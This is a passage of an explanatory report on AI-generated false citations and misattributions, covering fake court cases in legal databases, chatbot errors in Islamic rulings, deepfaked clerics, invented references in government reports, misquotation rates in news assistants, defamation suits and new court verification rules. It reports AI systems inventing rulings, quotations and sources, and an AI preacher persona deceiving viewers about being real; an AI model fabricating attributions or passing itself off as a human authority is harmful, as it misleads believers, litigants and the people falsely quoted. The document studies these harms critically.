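When Castel punished the lawyers in *Mata*, he attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling, with a do-not-cite watermark. Westlaw and Lexis then loaded the opinion's full text into their databases, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts. They also added links to its citations, and those links led to other fake cases. Within a few days, both companies had replaced the text with an image of the opinion and added disclaimers.

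Both databases now leave invented citations in the rulings that discuss them, because the citations are part of the record, but they add a notice at the top and remove the links. In June 2026, Lexis was also introducing a pink warning symbol and planning to explain what was wrong with each suspect citation. Both databases have occasionally failed to remove a link from a fake case's name to a real decision when the two had the same reference number.

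As of 5 June 2026, such a notice appeared on 889 decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases at about the same time. Some notices could be missing, but the difference does not prove it, because the three collections may not cover the same decisions.

So far there is little sign that these fakes mislead later courts. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times according to Lexis and 265 times according to Westlaw. Only the Fifth Circuit had cited *Varghese*, and it did so while describing the danger of hallucinated cases.

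*Varghese* is the most famous fake, however, so lawyers are unusually likely to recognise it. The notices also appear only if a court has identified the false citation. If a judge unknowingly adopts an invented case, the databases will show it as part of a genuine ruling, without a warning, until somebody spots the error.

False citations may fool software more easily than they fool lawyers. In Liu and colleagues' citation-checking test, GPT-5 accepted *Walters v. Benedict College* after finding a federal court document that cited it. *Varghese* also appears in a federal court document, and a program that reads only a short passage could miss the warning attached to it.

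## What harm do false rulings do in religious guidance?

A false ruling from a chatbot could lead a believer to pray in a way that their own school considers invalid, or to give an inheritance to the wrong relative. Researchers and journalists have documented many false answers and several deliberate forgeries of clerics' words. They have recorded almost nothing about what people did in response, so nobody knows how much harm has resulted.

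### Who asks, and how often?

The best figures on use come from OpenAI. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, receives about 70 million questions about religion each week, according to Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026). Between September 2025 and September 2026, 45% of these questions concerned Islam, or roughly 31.5 million a week, and 34% concerned Christianity, or roughly 24 million.

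These figures count questions rather than people, and many of the questions don't ask for a ruling. Half of the Christian questions were attempts to understand the Bible, according to Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*. The article adds that some people may be asking about a faith other than their own. A pupil's question for an essay on Ramadan counts the same as a Muslim's question about whether an injection breaks the fast.

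Elmahjub and colleagues write that "millions of Muslims" turn to language models for religious guidance. *Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning* and Koru's *Does AI rebuild authority or dissolve it?* (2026) make much the same claim, and none of the three gives a count. The claim is probably true. If each person sent ten questions about Islam a week, OpenAI's figures would imply about three million people on ChatGPT alone, but the figures don't show how many of them are Muslims, want a ruling, or follow the answer. When a member of Singapore's parliament asked how common such use was among the country's Muslims, the government's reply, MCCY's *Use of Generative AI by Muslims in Singapore* (2026), gave no figure.

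Koru guesses that people in Turkey now take their religious questions to chatbots instead of Google. His evidence is indirect. Google searches there for "caiz mi" ("is it religiously permitted?") rose from the mid-2000s and began to fall in the 2020s. The timing fits, but a fall in searches can't show where people took their questions instead.

Better evidence on what people ask comes from Ansari, an Islamic assistant that had handled more than 140,000 conversations by March 2026. Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (*Ansari*, 2026) sorted a random sample of 10,000 conversations by purpose. Questions about practice were about as common as questions about understanding texts and history. People asked, for example, what to do about anaesthesia while fasting, or whether they could eat from a shared platter. These users chose a specialist religious tool, so the mix on ChatGPT may be different. Ansari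 is also much smaller than ChatGPT, with about 290 conversations a day.

Most of the survey evidence is American and mainly about Christians. About a third of practising Christians told Barna, a research firm, that they had used AI for spiritual guidance or Bible questions in the past month. Nearly a third of all US adults trust spiritual advice from AI as much as a pastor's, according to Word In Black's *Survey One in Three Americans Trust AI as Much as a Pastor* (2026). Yet respondents to a Pew survey described by Church Times did not want AI to advise people about their faith. These results can all be true, since a sizeable minority may use AI for religious advice even if most people don't want it to give any.

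*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that the more religious Americans were, the more often they sought moral advice from chatbots, mainly because they sought advice from more sources. That is mildly reassuring, because someone who asks several people has more chances to learn that one answer was wrong. But each of the two samples of about 350 people included only four Muslims, so the study provides very little evidence about people who ask for Islamic rulings.

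### No opponent and no judge

Tawheed Khan, a hospital administrator in Leeds, told Hyphen (*AI has ‘revolutionised’ Islamic learning. Is it coming for scholars next?*, 2025) that in most cases he would ask ChatGPT and "not want to pester a shaikh or an imam". His reason is considerate, but it means that the person most likely to notice a mistake doesn't see the answer.

In a private chat, only the user can check the answer, and they asked because they didn't know it, whereas in a lawsuit the other side has a strong reason to check every citation and a judge may check them too. *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law* (Omran, Hassan and Hassan, 2026) points out that a trained mufti can test an opinion against the texts and the methods of a school, while other people rely on less rigorous standards. A scholar's name may make the answer more convincing without making it easier to verify. Even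 Ansari, which searches religious texts before it answers, cites primary sources in only about 65% of its answers.

Chatbots may also fail to suggest that users ask someone qualified. In Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, described studies in which AI systems encouraged users to discuss life's challenges with parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not with "a pastor, a rabbi, an imam ...".

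Suppose a man who follows the Shafi'i school asks a chatbot whether he must wash again before praying if he has touched his wife's hand. His school requires it, but the chatbot gives him the Hanafi ruling, that an ordinary touch makes no difference, and calls it Shafi'i.

He now prays without washing and believes he is following his school. Those prayers are invalid under its rules, and he should repeat them. If this happens before one prayer a day, he will have 365 to repeat after a year. He may never find out, because a search for the ruling will turn up respectable Hanafi sources that support it. Some jurists would accept his prayers because a recognised school considers them valid, although he never chose to rely on the Hanafi view.

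The opposite mistake would do much less damage. A Hanafi who received the Shafi'i rule would wash more often than his school requires, and his prayers would still be valid. A benchmark would count each mistake as one error, so even an accurate error rate is a poor measure of harm.

The same kind of mistake can cost someone money when the question is about inheritance. Mouhoub lists inheritance among the subjects on which an answer should make clear whose position it follows. Suppose someone dies leaving $90,000 to be divided, and the only heirs are a paternal grandfather and a full brother. Abu Hanifa held that the grandfather excludes the brother and inherits everything. In the Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools they share the estate, so each would get $45,000. If a Shafi'i family followed Abu Hanifa's rule because a chatbot called it Shafi'i, the brother would lose his $45,000. He would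 have a reason to question the answer, however, while nobody has one in the case of the prayers.

### Are these errors worse than legal ones?

Elmahjub and colleagues argue that hallucinations about Islamic law take "qualitatively different and more severe forms" than those about secular law. They say such errors can distort religious practice, undermine scholars' authority, and have spiritual and social consequences that civil legal errors do not.

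This combines two claims, that the harm is different in kind and that it is greater. The first is easy to defend for worship. A court can order a lawyer to repay costs, but it can't compensate someone for a year of prayers that he now believes were invalid. Invented hadiths also have no close legal equivalent. Mouhoub considers them especially serious because users may treat them as evidence of what the Prophet said. Kadous and colleagues write that a model that invents a hadith "manufactures religious authority".

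The claim that the harm is greater is harder to defend because a fatwa is not binding. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ignore it or ask a mufti, and no court will enforce it. *From Virtual Ifta’ to AI Islam* (2026) describes how developers of fatwa-generating apps also add disclaimers that separate their answers from authoritative fatwas. But someone who asks whether a prayer is valid usually wants to follow the answer, and a disclaimer doesn't identify which part of it is false.

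Another objection is that people misquoted religious authorities long before chatbots existed. One well-known saying, misattributed to the Prophet, tells Muslims to seek knowledge even as far as China. ZMO, a research centre in Berlin, published a small test of whether chatbots recognise the misattribution. *Seeking a fatwa?* (Ata, 2026) reports that the Fatwa Council of the United Arab Emirates has warned about rulings from anonymous social media accounts. *When algorithms pretend to issue fatwas* (Alghifari, Artalim Zaim and colleagues, 2026) argues that unqualified sources are systematically more visible online.

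The extra harm from chatbots therefore depends on what people would have used instead. Khan might have asked an imam, so a false answer could leave him worse off. Someone with no mosque nearby might have relied on an anonymous website, so a chatbot could be an improvement. To measure the difference, researchers would need to put the same questions to chatbots, websites and local imams and check all the attributions the same way.

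A third objection is that legal errors can deprive people of their liberty or livelihood. In *Couvrette*, the client permanently lost claims after her side filed false citations, and false citations by prosecutors could contribute to a prison sentence. Many mistakes about ritual are minor by comparison. Islamic law generally doesn't treat an honest mistake as a sin, although the person may have to repeat the act.

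The dispute partly depends on beliefs that no experiment can test. A devout person may care more about a year of invalid prayers than about a fine, while someone without religious beliefs may see no lasting harm in them. This difference mostly disappears when a ruling concerns money. *Islamic knowledge survey* warns that errors in inheritance or financial rulings could harm people's rights, as false legal advice does.

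Elmahjub and colleagues measured how often models are wrong but not the consequences, so their evidence does not show that religious errors are more severe. There is a better case that religious errors last longer, because a false citation in a court filing has a fair chance of being discovered within months, while a false rule about washing can become a habit that nobody ever questions.

### Could one school crowd out the others?

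Even accurate answers could narrow a tradition if they kept presenting the same school's view. Elmahjub and colleagues warn that datasets drawn from a single source of fatwas could create a "legal monoculture" that erases the diversity of Islamic law. Believers might then mistake one school's ruling for the ruling of Islam.

The systems tested so far don't all lean the same way. GPT-4o did better on Hanafi questions than on Maliki ones in FiqhQA, while Kadous and colleagues report that Ansari leans towards the Shafi'i school on the fiqh (Islamic law) section of IslamicMMLU. Jan (2026), in *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*, compared GPT-4o's answers on yoga with those of human scholars and institutions, and found the model biased towards permissiveness. One topic is weak evidence of a general bias, and being permissive is different from favouring a particular school. Still, these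 results suggest that someone who relies on one chatbot may get a consistent slant, even if chatbots as a group don't share it.

Ansari's instructions show how hard this is to avoid. They tell the model to present the main positions objectively, emphasise consensus, and avoid promoting minority opinions as mainstream. Those are sensible precautions against misattribution, but they could also make minority views harder to find. Someone has to decide which positions count as main ones, and the instructions place Ansari in the Sunni tradition from the start. (The developers publish them, so outsiders can at least inspect the choice.)

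The problem could get worse when websites share a system. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) reports that Fanar-Sadiq, the system with standardised citations and calculators, now serves the major websites IslamWeb and IslamOnline and has processed "millions of user queries", but it gives no exact count. A reader who compares two websites may notice a mistake if they employ different scholars, but if both use the same system, the reader may get the same mistake twice and take it as confirmation.

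### Accidental errors

In the clearest example of a wrong ruling from a widely used chatbot, ChatGPT told users as recently as mid-2025 that washing the knees was a preferred part of ablution, the ritual washing before prayer. Kadous and colleagues write that no Qur'anic verse, hadith or school of Islamic law mentions the practice. They don't say how many people received the answer or whether anyone acted on it, but someone who did would have added a needless step, which probably wouldn't invalidate the washing.

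Other examples come from deliberate tests. Alghifari and colleagues asked six AI platforms how the four main Sunni schools treat *tayammum*, the dry ablution Muslims perform with earth when they can't use water. All six made errors, including those designed for Islamic content. Journalists tried 15 AI platforms on fatwas, Qur'anic interpretation and dreams, and found errors in how they handled religious texts, according to فيتو's *المؤشر العالمي للفتوى يكشف خريطة الشائعات محليا ودوليا* (2026), an Egyptian news report. These tests show that the systems can mislead people, but the testers were looking for mistakes and presumably didn't follow the advice.

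User complaints come closer to showing real harm. Kadous and colleagues reviewed 1,914 pieces of feedback on Ansari and flagged 28 as serious (1.5%, though they report 2.7%). The most common complaints were that the assistant got stuck in loops, was wrong, or didn't answer the question. It also gave some users the previous year's dates for Ramadan. Ramadan moves about 11 days earlier each year, so anyone who trusted those dates would have started fasting late. An ordinary factual error like this can affect worship even though it isn't a misattribution.

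User feedback probably misses the most convincing false attributions. Users can tell when an assistant is stuck in a loop, but they won't complain about a false Hanafi ruling that they believe.

### Deliberate forgeries

Deliberate forgery is easier to document because the forger has to publish the fake for it to work. The Egyptian report describes a study by the Global Fatwa Index of Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's fatwa authority. The study distinguishes between fake fatwas attributed to a scholar or institution, wrong answers from AI models, and synthetic recordings that use a cleric's voice or image. It warns that people are imitating well-known clerics to spread false fatwas or sell products.

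In November 2026, the office of İbrahim Şerif, the elected mufti of Komotini in northern Greece, announced that it had found fake videos using his name, his image and an AI imitation of his voice. The office started legal action and asked the public to disregard anything outside its official channels, according to Haberler's *Gümülcine Müftüsü Şerif'in yapay zeka sahte videoları için hukuki süreç başlatıldı* (2026). When a language model misquotes a mufti in a private chat, he has no comparable public material to find or deny.

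Some forgeries use religious figures for purposes unrelated to religious law. In Pakistan, AI-generated audio falsely attributed remarks about the cleric and politician Fazlur Rehman's mental health to his son, according to Geo News' *Fact-check* (2026). These remarks could not be mistaken for a fatwa.

In other cases, the cleric does not exist. *Ketika Ustadzah AI Dikira Pendakwah Sungguhan* (Sakinah, 2026) describes "Ustazah Hajar", a preacher with 997,000 TikTok followers who turned out to be an AI character. Many Indonesian viewers had thought she was real. The deception concerns her authority, since viewers may assume that a preacher has studied under teachers and answers to a community. They can be deceived in this way even if what she teaches is accurate and her videos misquote no real preacher.

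A Christian case involved less deception. Zheng and colleagues note that an AI "priest" on the website Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of its launch, after a public backlash. Church Times also describes an art installation in a Swiss chapel, where an "AI Jesus" avatar in a confessional answered visitors' questions about love, war and suffering with words based on scripture. Neither account describes anyone following a false ruling.

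Comparable Jewish and Hindu incidents are harder to find. This may be mainly because researchers have built most tests of religious attribution around Islam, rather than because the errors are less common in Jewish and Hindu guidance.

Accidental errors can also become hard to tell from forgeries once people share a chatbot's answers. The Global Fatwa Index describes a shift from inventing fatwas in scholars' names towards asking AI tools for answers and circulating them as reliable religious information. Someone who posts a model's accidental error may believe it, be careless about it, or know that it is false, and the post will usually look the same in each case.

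### Why there is no register of cases

Charlotin can count false citations in court because judges describe them in public decisions. Religious guidance has no equivalent record. A conversation with a chatbot is private, there is no opponent with a reason to expose the error, and the user may never discover it. A user who does discover it may ask an imam what to do next, but that conversation is usually private too.

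Ansari's developers keep conversations to check their quality but avoid storing identifying metadata. That is a reasonable way to treat questions about faith, but it makes it hard to find out whether a user who received a false ruling acted on it.

People would also disagree about what belongs in a register. A court can usually establish whether a case exists, but if a chatbot gives a minority Hanafi opinion as "the Hanafi view", one scholar might call that a false attribution and another an acceptable simplification.

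The lack of recorded victims is therefore weak evidence that there are few. Suppose that only one in 100 of the questions about Islam that ChatGPT receives each week is about the position of a particular jurist or school, and that one in 100 of the answers to those questions contains a false attribution. That would produce about 3,150 false attributions a week. Both rates are invented for illustration, and the calculation doesn't estimate how many people would act on the answers.

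Fatwa offices could collect some of the missing evidence by recording whether a questioner mentions a chatbot's earlier answer, what that answer was, and whether the person had already followed it. Their records would still leave out people like Khan, who ask a chatbot because they don't want to bother a scholar.

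## What happens to the people who are falsely quoted?

A text may make a false claim about someone, credit them with words they never said, or list a nonexistent work under their name. Several people are suing AI companies over false claims about themselves, and some judges have let those cases proceed. Someone credited with an invented but respectable opinion is much less likely to win in court and usually has to accept a correction instead.

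James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. He alleges that in May 2025 Google stated he was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia". Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. If he is right, Google made a false statement about him and wrongly attributed it to Wikipedia.

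### Papers that nobody wrote

In May 2025, a US presidential commission published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The report cited 522 studies, according to Fortune's *RFK Jr.'s 'MAHA report' revealed to have cited studies that don't exist* (2025). Journalists at the US news website NOTUS found that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist.

One of the seven was a paper on adolescent anxiety that listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author. She had not written it, though the reference was plausible because she studies mental health and substance use. Guohua Li, a Columbia University professor apparently named in one of the citations, called it "totally fabricated" and said he did not know Noah Kreski, another researcher credited in the report. International Business Times' *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*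 also quotes Keyes as saying that she would gladly send a correction but had not learned where.

The people named in a false reference are often the best placed to notice it. Only 1.3% of the references in this report were to sources that apparently did not exist. Someone who checked 20 references at random would have had a 76% chance of finding none of these, but Keyes needed to see only one to notice the problem.

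The commission also misdescribed real studies. Mariana Figueiro told NOTUS that her research on screens and sleep involved college students. The report used it as evidence about children and named the wrong journal. Joanne McKenzie said her team's review compared antidepressants with each other and with placebo, and did not cover psychotherapy. Both comments appear in Undark's *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025).

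The health department said it had corrected "minor citation and formatting errors", according to Michigan Public's *White House acknowledges problems in RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' report* (2025). That description is reasonable for a misspelt name or a broken link, but not for a paper that nobody wrote or a study of adults presented as a study of children.

It is not certain that a language model produced these references, so the case is better evidence of how invented references affect the scholars they name than of how models behave.

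### A judge misquoted by a consultant

The use of AI is clearer in a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government, which paid about A$440,000 for it and published it in July 2025. The report reviewed the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. It cited a book called *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* ten times, but no such book exists, according to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI*.

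*Deloitte to part repay government over dodgy AI report* (Johnson, 2025) notes that the report also contained an invented quotation from a real judgment, *Amato v the Commonwealth*. *Amato* is a leading case on "robo-debt", an earlier government scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. The report attributed the quotation to the Federal Court judge Jennifer Davies and misspelt her name.

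Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, exposed the errors. He contacted a newspaper after realising that the report cited his colleagues' books for conclusions inconsistent with their work. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had commissioned the report. One of its deputy secretaries then wrote to Deloitte that a journalist had raised serious concerns, and asked for a response the same day.

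The department uploaded a revised version just before a long weekend in October. Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and rewritten the reference list, according to Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). The new version also disclosed that the firm had used GPT-4o, according to BusinessNow.mt's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian government*. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee, Newsday (2025) reported, but the money went to the government rather than to the people the report had misquoted.

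The correction may have created new misattributions. Karp, a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review*, reported that two academics questioned why the revised version cited their work. They worried that Deloitte had replaced false references with real publications that had little or nothing to do with welfare compliance. If so, the correction failed in the same way as the one in *Leiske*, and it made things worse for the two academics, because the original version had not cited them for something they never studied.

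### How often do AI assistants misquote people in the news?

One of the largest tests is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, collected in May and June 2025. The broadcasters had put 30 questions to each assistant, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and asked it to use their own reports where possible.

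Of these answers, 1,053 contained a direct quotation. The journalists checked both the wording and the speaker, and found significant problems with quotation accuracy in 12% of those answers. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which used the fewest quotations. Those figures imply roughly 11% for ChatGPT and Perplexity combined. About 5% of all answers seriously misquoted someone.

Some of the misquotations were:

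| Supposed speaker | What the assistant attributed to them | What the journalists found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharon Graham, a British union leader | Members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000" | She said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts of up to £8,000" |
| Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister | "stupid trade war" | He said "It's a very stupid thing to do" |
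| Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president | A minerals deal was "balanced and fair" | His minister Yulia Svyrydenko said it |
| Birmingham City Council | A sentence about supporting its employees | The sentence appears to be invented |

The assistants also misrepresented the broadcasters. In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited information to a news organisation or other source but gave no link to it, or linked to a different source. No other assistant did this in more than 4%. The EBU acknowledges that the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's reports may have encouraged this, so the rate could be lower in ordinary use.

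Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. This is the same kind of mistake as crediting a court with a ruling on a point it never addressed. Assistants also made up links to broadcasters' websites, and Norway's NRK worried that readers who followed a dead link on a controversial subject might think the broadcaster had quietly removed an article.

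Broadcasters have some reason to fear for their reputations. In a BBC survey of British adults, 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors, though their actual reactions may differ.

The journalists may have been strict because they were rating how assistants handled their own employers' work. But checking a quotation against its source leaves less room for opinion than judging whether an answer has enough context. In the first round of BBC research, 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article, according to Nieman Lab. The two figures don't show a trend, because the earlier one counts quotations and the later one counts answers, which may each contain several.

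The study also tested old models. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, so the figures are not a good guide to how often the models of late 2026 misquote people. The EBU was still citing the study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

### Suing over a false claim

Defamation is a false statement to other people that damages someone's reputation. American public figures must also prove *actual malice*, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

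*Walters v. OpenAI* shows that such a claim can fail in several ways. In May 2023, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrongly reported that the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl discovered within about 90 minutes that this was false and never published it, according to ABA Journal.

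A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. It gave three separate reasons, which Goldman, a law professor, quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*:

- **Meaning.** Riehl knew that ChatGPT invented things, and he had seen its warnings. A reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact.
- **Fault.** Walters had no evidence that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable publisher would. The court held that knowing a product can make mistakes is not negligence, because otherwise a developer would be liable for every error regardless of how careful it had been. Walters was also a public figure, and he could not show actual malice.
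- **Damage.** Walters admitted that he had suffered none. He had not asked for a retraction either, which ruled out punitive damages.

The reasoning about warnings matters most for other cases. ChatGPT's users saw a notice that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", according to a court filing by OpenAI. Walters compared the notice to a neighbourhood gossip saying "I don't know if this is true or not, but …", quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. Goldman points out that if such warnings are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind are pointless.

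The court's conclusion was reasonable for Riehl, but it wouldn't fit many other users. The EBU cites BBC research in which just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Despite the warning at the bottom of the screen, they evidently don't think a chatbot's statements might be made up.

Later plaintiffs have got further. In October 2025, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, including that he had been convicted of assault and that women had accused him of rape. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case. Google argued that its warnings meant no reasonable person would rely on the output. Adams deferred that question because she could not yet tell which warnings users had seen. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike the test Google took from *Walters*,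 does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement.

Starbuck's best evidence of fault may be that he complained before the statements appeared. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements date from 14 August or later. A plaintiff has to prove actual malice in the people responsible for a statement, but usually no employee has written or even read a chatbot's answer. A complaint gives someone at the company a chance to learn that the output is false. It may still not be enough to prove actual malice, because a model can produce a new false claim that the complaint did not mention. Adams did not know what Starbuck's letters contained.

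Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker, such as a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. That number could easily be another hallucination. Adams accepted it only because, at this stage, a Delaware plaintiff has to show that a claim is possible, not probable. Google had also agreed to assume, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory. The ruling lets Starbuck look for evidence but doesn't establish that Google defamed him.

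Keene's case is at a similar stage. A federal judge in Illinois let part of it proceed in September 2026, and Keene now alleges the false statements continued until late that month. Google had argued that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from reading AI Overviews as fact, according to *Google* (Mealey's, 2026).

Another plaintiff, LTL LED, claims a kind of loss that Walters did not have. The company alleges that customers cancelled contracts after a Google tool published an invented statement, and it is seeking more than $100 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. A federal court sent the case back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026.

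In its motion against Starbuck, Google did not claim immunity under Section 230, an American law that usually protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) argues that the law does not protect AI-generated text.

A court in Munich reached a similar conclusion under German law. Two publishers complained that AI Overviews falsely linked them to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own words (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*) and temporarily ordered Google to stop spreading the claims. It also held that a warning to check the information did not protect the company, according to ASIS International. The ruling is preliminary and Google said it would appeal, but such an order may be more useful to someone in the publishers' position than a claim for damages that takes years.

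### An invented but respectable opinion

All of these plaintiffs complain about claims that discredit them. Keyes and Davies differ because few people would think less of an epidemiologist for writing about adolescent anxiety, or of a judge for making a sensible remark about welfare law. Their names gave credibility to statements they never made, but that is not normally enough for defamation.

An invented quotation can be defamatory if it makes the speaker look bad. The US Supreme Court recognised this in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a case about quotations in a magazine profile. It also held that altering a public figure's words can show actual malice only if the change materially affects their meaning. By that standard, Sharon Graham would probably lose a case over "drastic pay reductions", because her own words meant much the same. An imam would have a better case if a chatbot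 falsely quoted him as permitting alcohol, since his congregation might stop trusting him.

European data-protection law may be more useful than defamation law when a fabricated quotation doesn't damage the person's reputation, because it gives living people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. However, deleting one false answer does not guarantee that the model won't produce the same attribution again in different words.

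Dead people who are falsely quoted have fewer legal options than living ones. Under English and American common law, generally, nobody can sue for defamation of a dead person, so neither Abu Hanifa's followers nor his editors could sue on his behalf. British copyright law gives people the right not to have a work falsely attributed to them, but that right ends 20 years after their death, which is too soon to help a medieval jurist. It may also not cover an invented reference, because the cited work does not exist.

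A school of Islamic law faces another obstacle. According to Adams, a defamatory statement must refer to the plaintiff. If a chatbot misstates the Hanafi position, an individual Hanafi scholar would struggle to show that the statement was about him. Scholars can publish a correction, but only if they find out about the error.

Courts, as government bodies, generally cannot sue for defamation in England or the United States either. When someone files an invented ruling, they can reject the filing and punish the lawyer, but that power is of little use when the false quotation appears elsewhere. Nobody had filed Deloitte's report in Davies's court, so an academic and a newspaper had to get it corrected.

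## Who has to check, and who answers for the error?

Hamad Al-Haroun did the legal research for his own case and his solicitor passed it on, so either of them could have caught the 18 invented citations by looking them up in a public database of judgments. The companies behind the AI tools might also have prevented them. The duty to check could fall on the person who relies on a text, the professional who passes it on, the company that built the model, or the public body that controls access to the sources.

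Courts mostly hold the person who signs a filing responsible for its errors. This works fairly well for lawyers, much less well for people who represent themselves, and barely at all for religious guidance, which usually nobody signs.

### The lawyer who signs

A lawyer is trained to check citations, charges for the work, and can lose their licence. In the United States, the usual starting point is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, an advisory opinion issued in July 2024 that applies lawyers' existing duties to these tools. Under the opinion, lawyers may not hand their professional judgment to a program, and they must check its output for false citations and misstatements of law before filing it. For other work, how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if the tool was designed for legal work and experience gives the lawyer good reason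 to trust it.

That concession now looks too generous. Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of test questions. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia* whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Experience is also a poor guide, because a lawyer will remember an unnoticed false citation as a success.

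In *Ayinde*, the High Court of Justice said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. This duty applies whichever AI tool they use, though the court's warning was mainly about freely available chatbots. The judges listed the government's database of legislation and the National Archives' database of judgments, which are both free, as well as the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable publishers. The barrister could have looked up the number of the fake *El Gendi* case in the National Archives' database and found that it belonged to a different case, about business rates.

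The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's research, so Al-Haroun's solicitor could not pass the responsibility to his client. The judges compared such reliance to relying on a trainee's work or an internet search. They also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure their lawyers comply, and warned that courts would ask in future cases whether they had.

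A policy alone is not enough, however. The city's lead lawyer in *Withers* worked at a firm that required her to check her software's output, but she still cited invented cases in a filing.

The main objection to relying on the signer to check a filing is that someone else has to check it when the signer doesn't. Liu and colleagues cite several decisions in which courts agreed that opponents, law clerks and judges are badly placed to do this checking. Someone also has to check judges' own rulings. Demir notes that California now requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output.

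### New wording in Florida and Texas

The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments* (2026) made a signature on a court filing a representation that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June 2026 and applies to anyone who signs, with or without a lawyer.

The change replaced varying local orders that had required people to disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate. Florida's courts can no longer impose such requirements. This is sensible, since an invented case does the same damage whether a person or an AI invented it, although disclosure might have helped clerks decide which filings to check first.

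A columnist for NY Daily Record (2026) wrote that having to put this in a rule "borders on absurd", because lawyers should obviously cite real authorities. But the new wording is stricter than the old. Florida's signers already represented that there were good grounds for a filing, though only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief". The new representation has no such limit. Read literally, it means that a lawyer who checked carefully and still cited a nonexistent case has broken the rule, but the judge doesn't have to punish the mistake.

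The Supreme Court of Texas's *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) sets out a similar but more detailed rule.

| | Florida | Texas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the signer represents | The authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | The signer has verified the filing's accuracy, including that its "legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated" |
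| Who has to comply | Lawyers and unrepresented parties | Lawyers and unrepresented parties |
| Possible sanctions | From a reprimand to dismissal of the case | The same range, but in proportion to the violation |
| Limits on the judge | Notice and an opportunity to be heard | Notice and an opportunity to respond, a presumption of good faith, and lesser sanctions before contempt, striking or dismissal, unless the judge explains why they would not work |
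| Status | In force since 15 June 2026 | Proposed on 26 June 2026 |

The Texas justices expected their rule to take effect on 1 October, but it apparently did not. A list of orders from the Supreme Court of Texas (2026) showed no final approval as of 22 September, and Demir still described the rule as a proposal in October. The State Bar of California had also proposed a duty to verify citations but had not adopted it when Demir wrote.

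The Texas rule explicitly mentions quotations and holdings, which matters because many errors involve real cases. On 19 October 2026, Charlotin's database listed 2,203 matters. By Demir's count, 933 of them (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. Florida's phrase "accurately cited" could cover those errors or mean only that the name, volume and page are right.

The Texas justices added that they did not intend the rule to govern disputes over how to interpret existing authorities. Some such limit is necessary, since lawyers legitimately argue about what a holding means. But it may also let a careless lawyer defend a false description by calling it an aggressive reading. The brief in *Mavy* would probably still break the rule, because it cited *Trevizo* for a requirement that does not appear in the decision.

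### Do sanctions deter?

Of the 2,203 matters in the database, 1,264 were from 2026, with more than two months of the year left. Some judges have concluded that mild punishment does not work. Liu and colleagues quote one who wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

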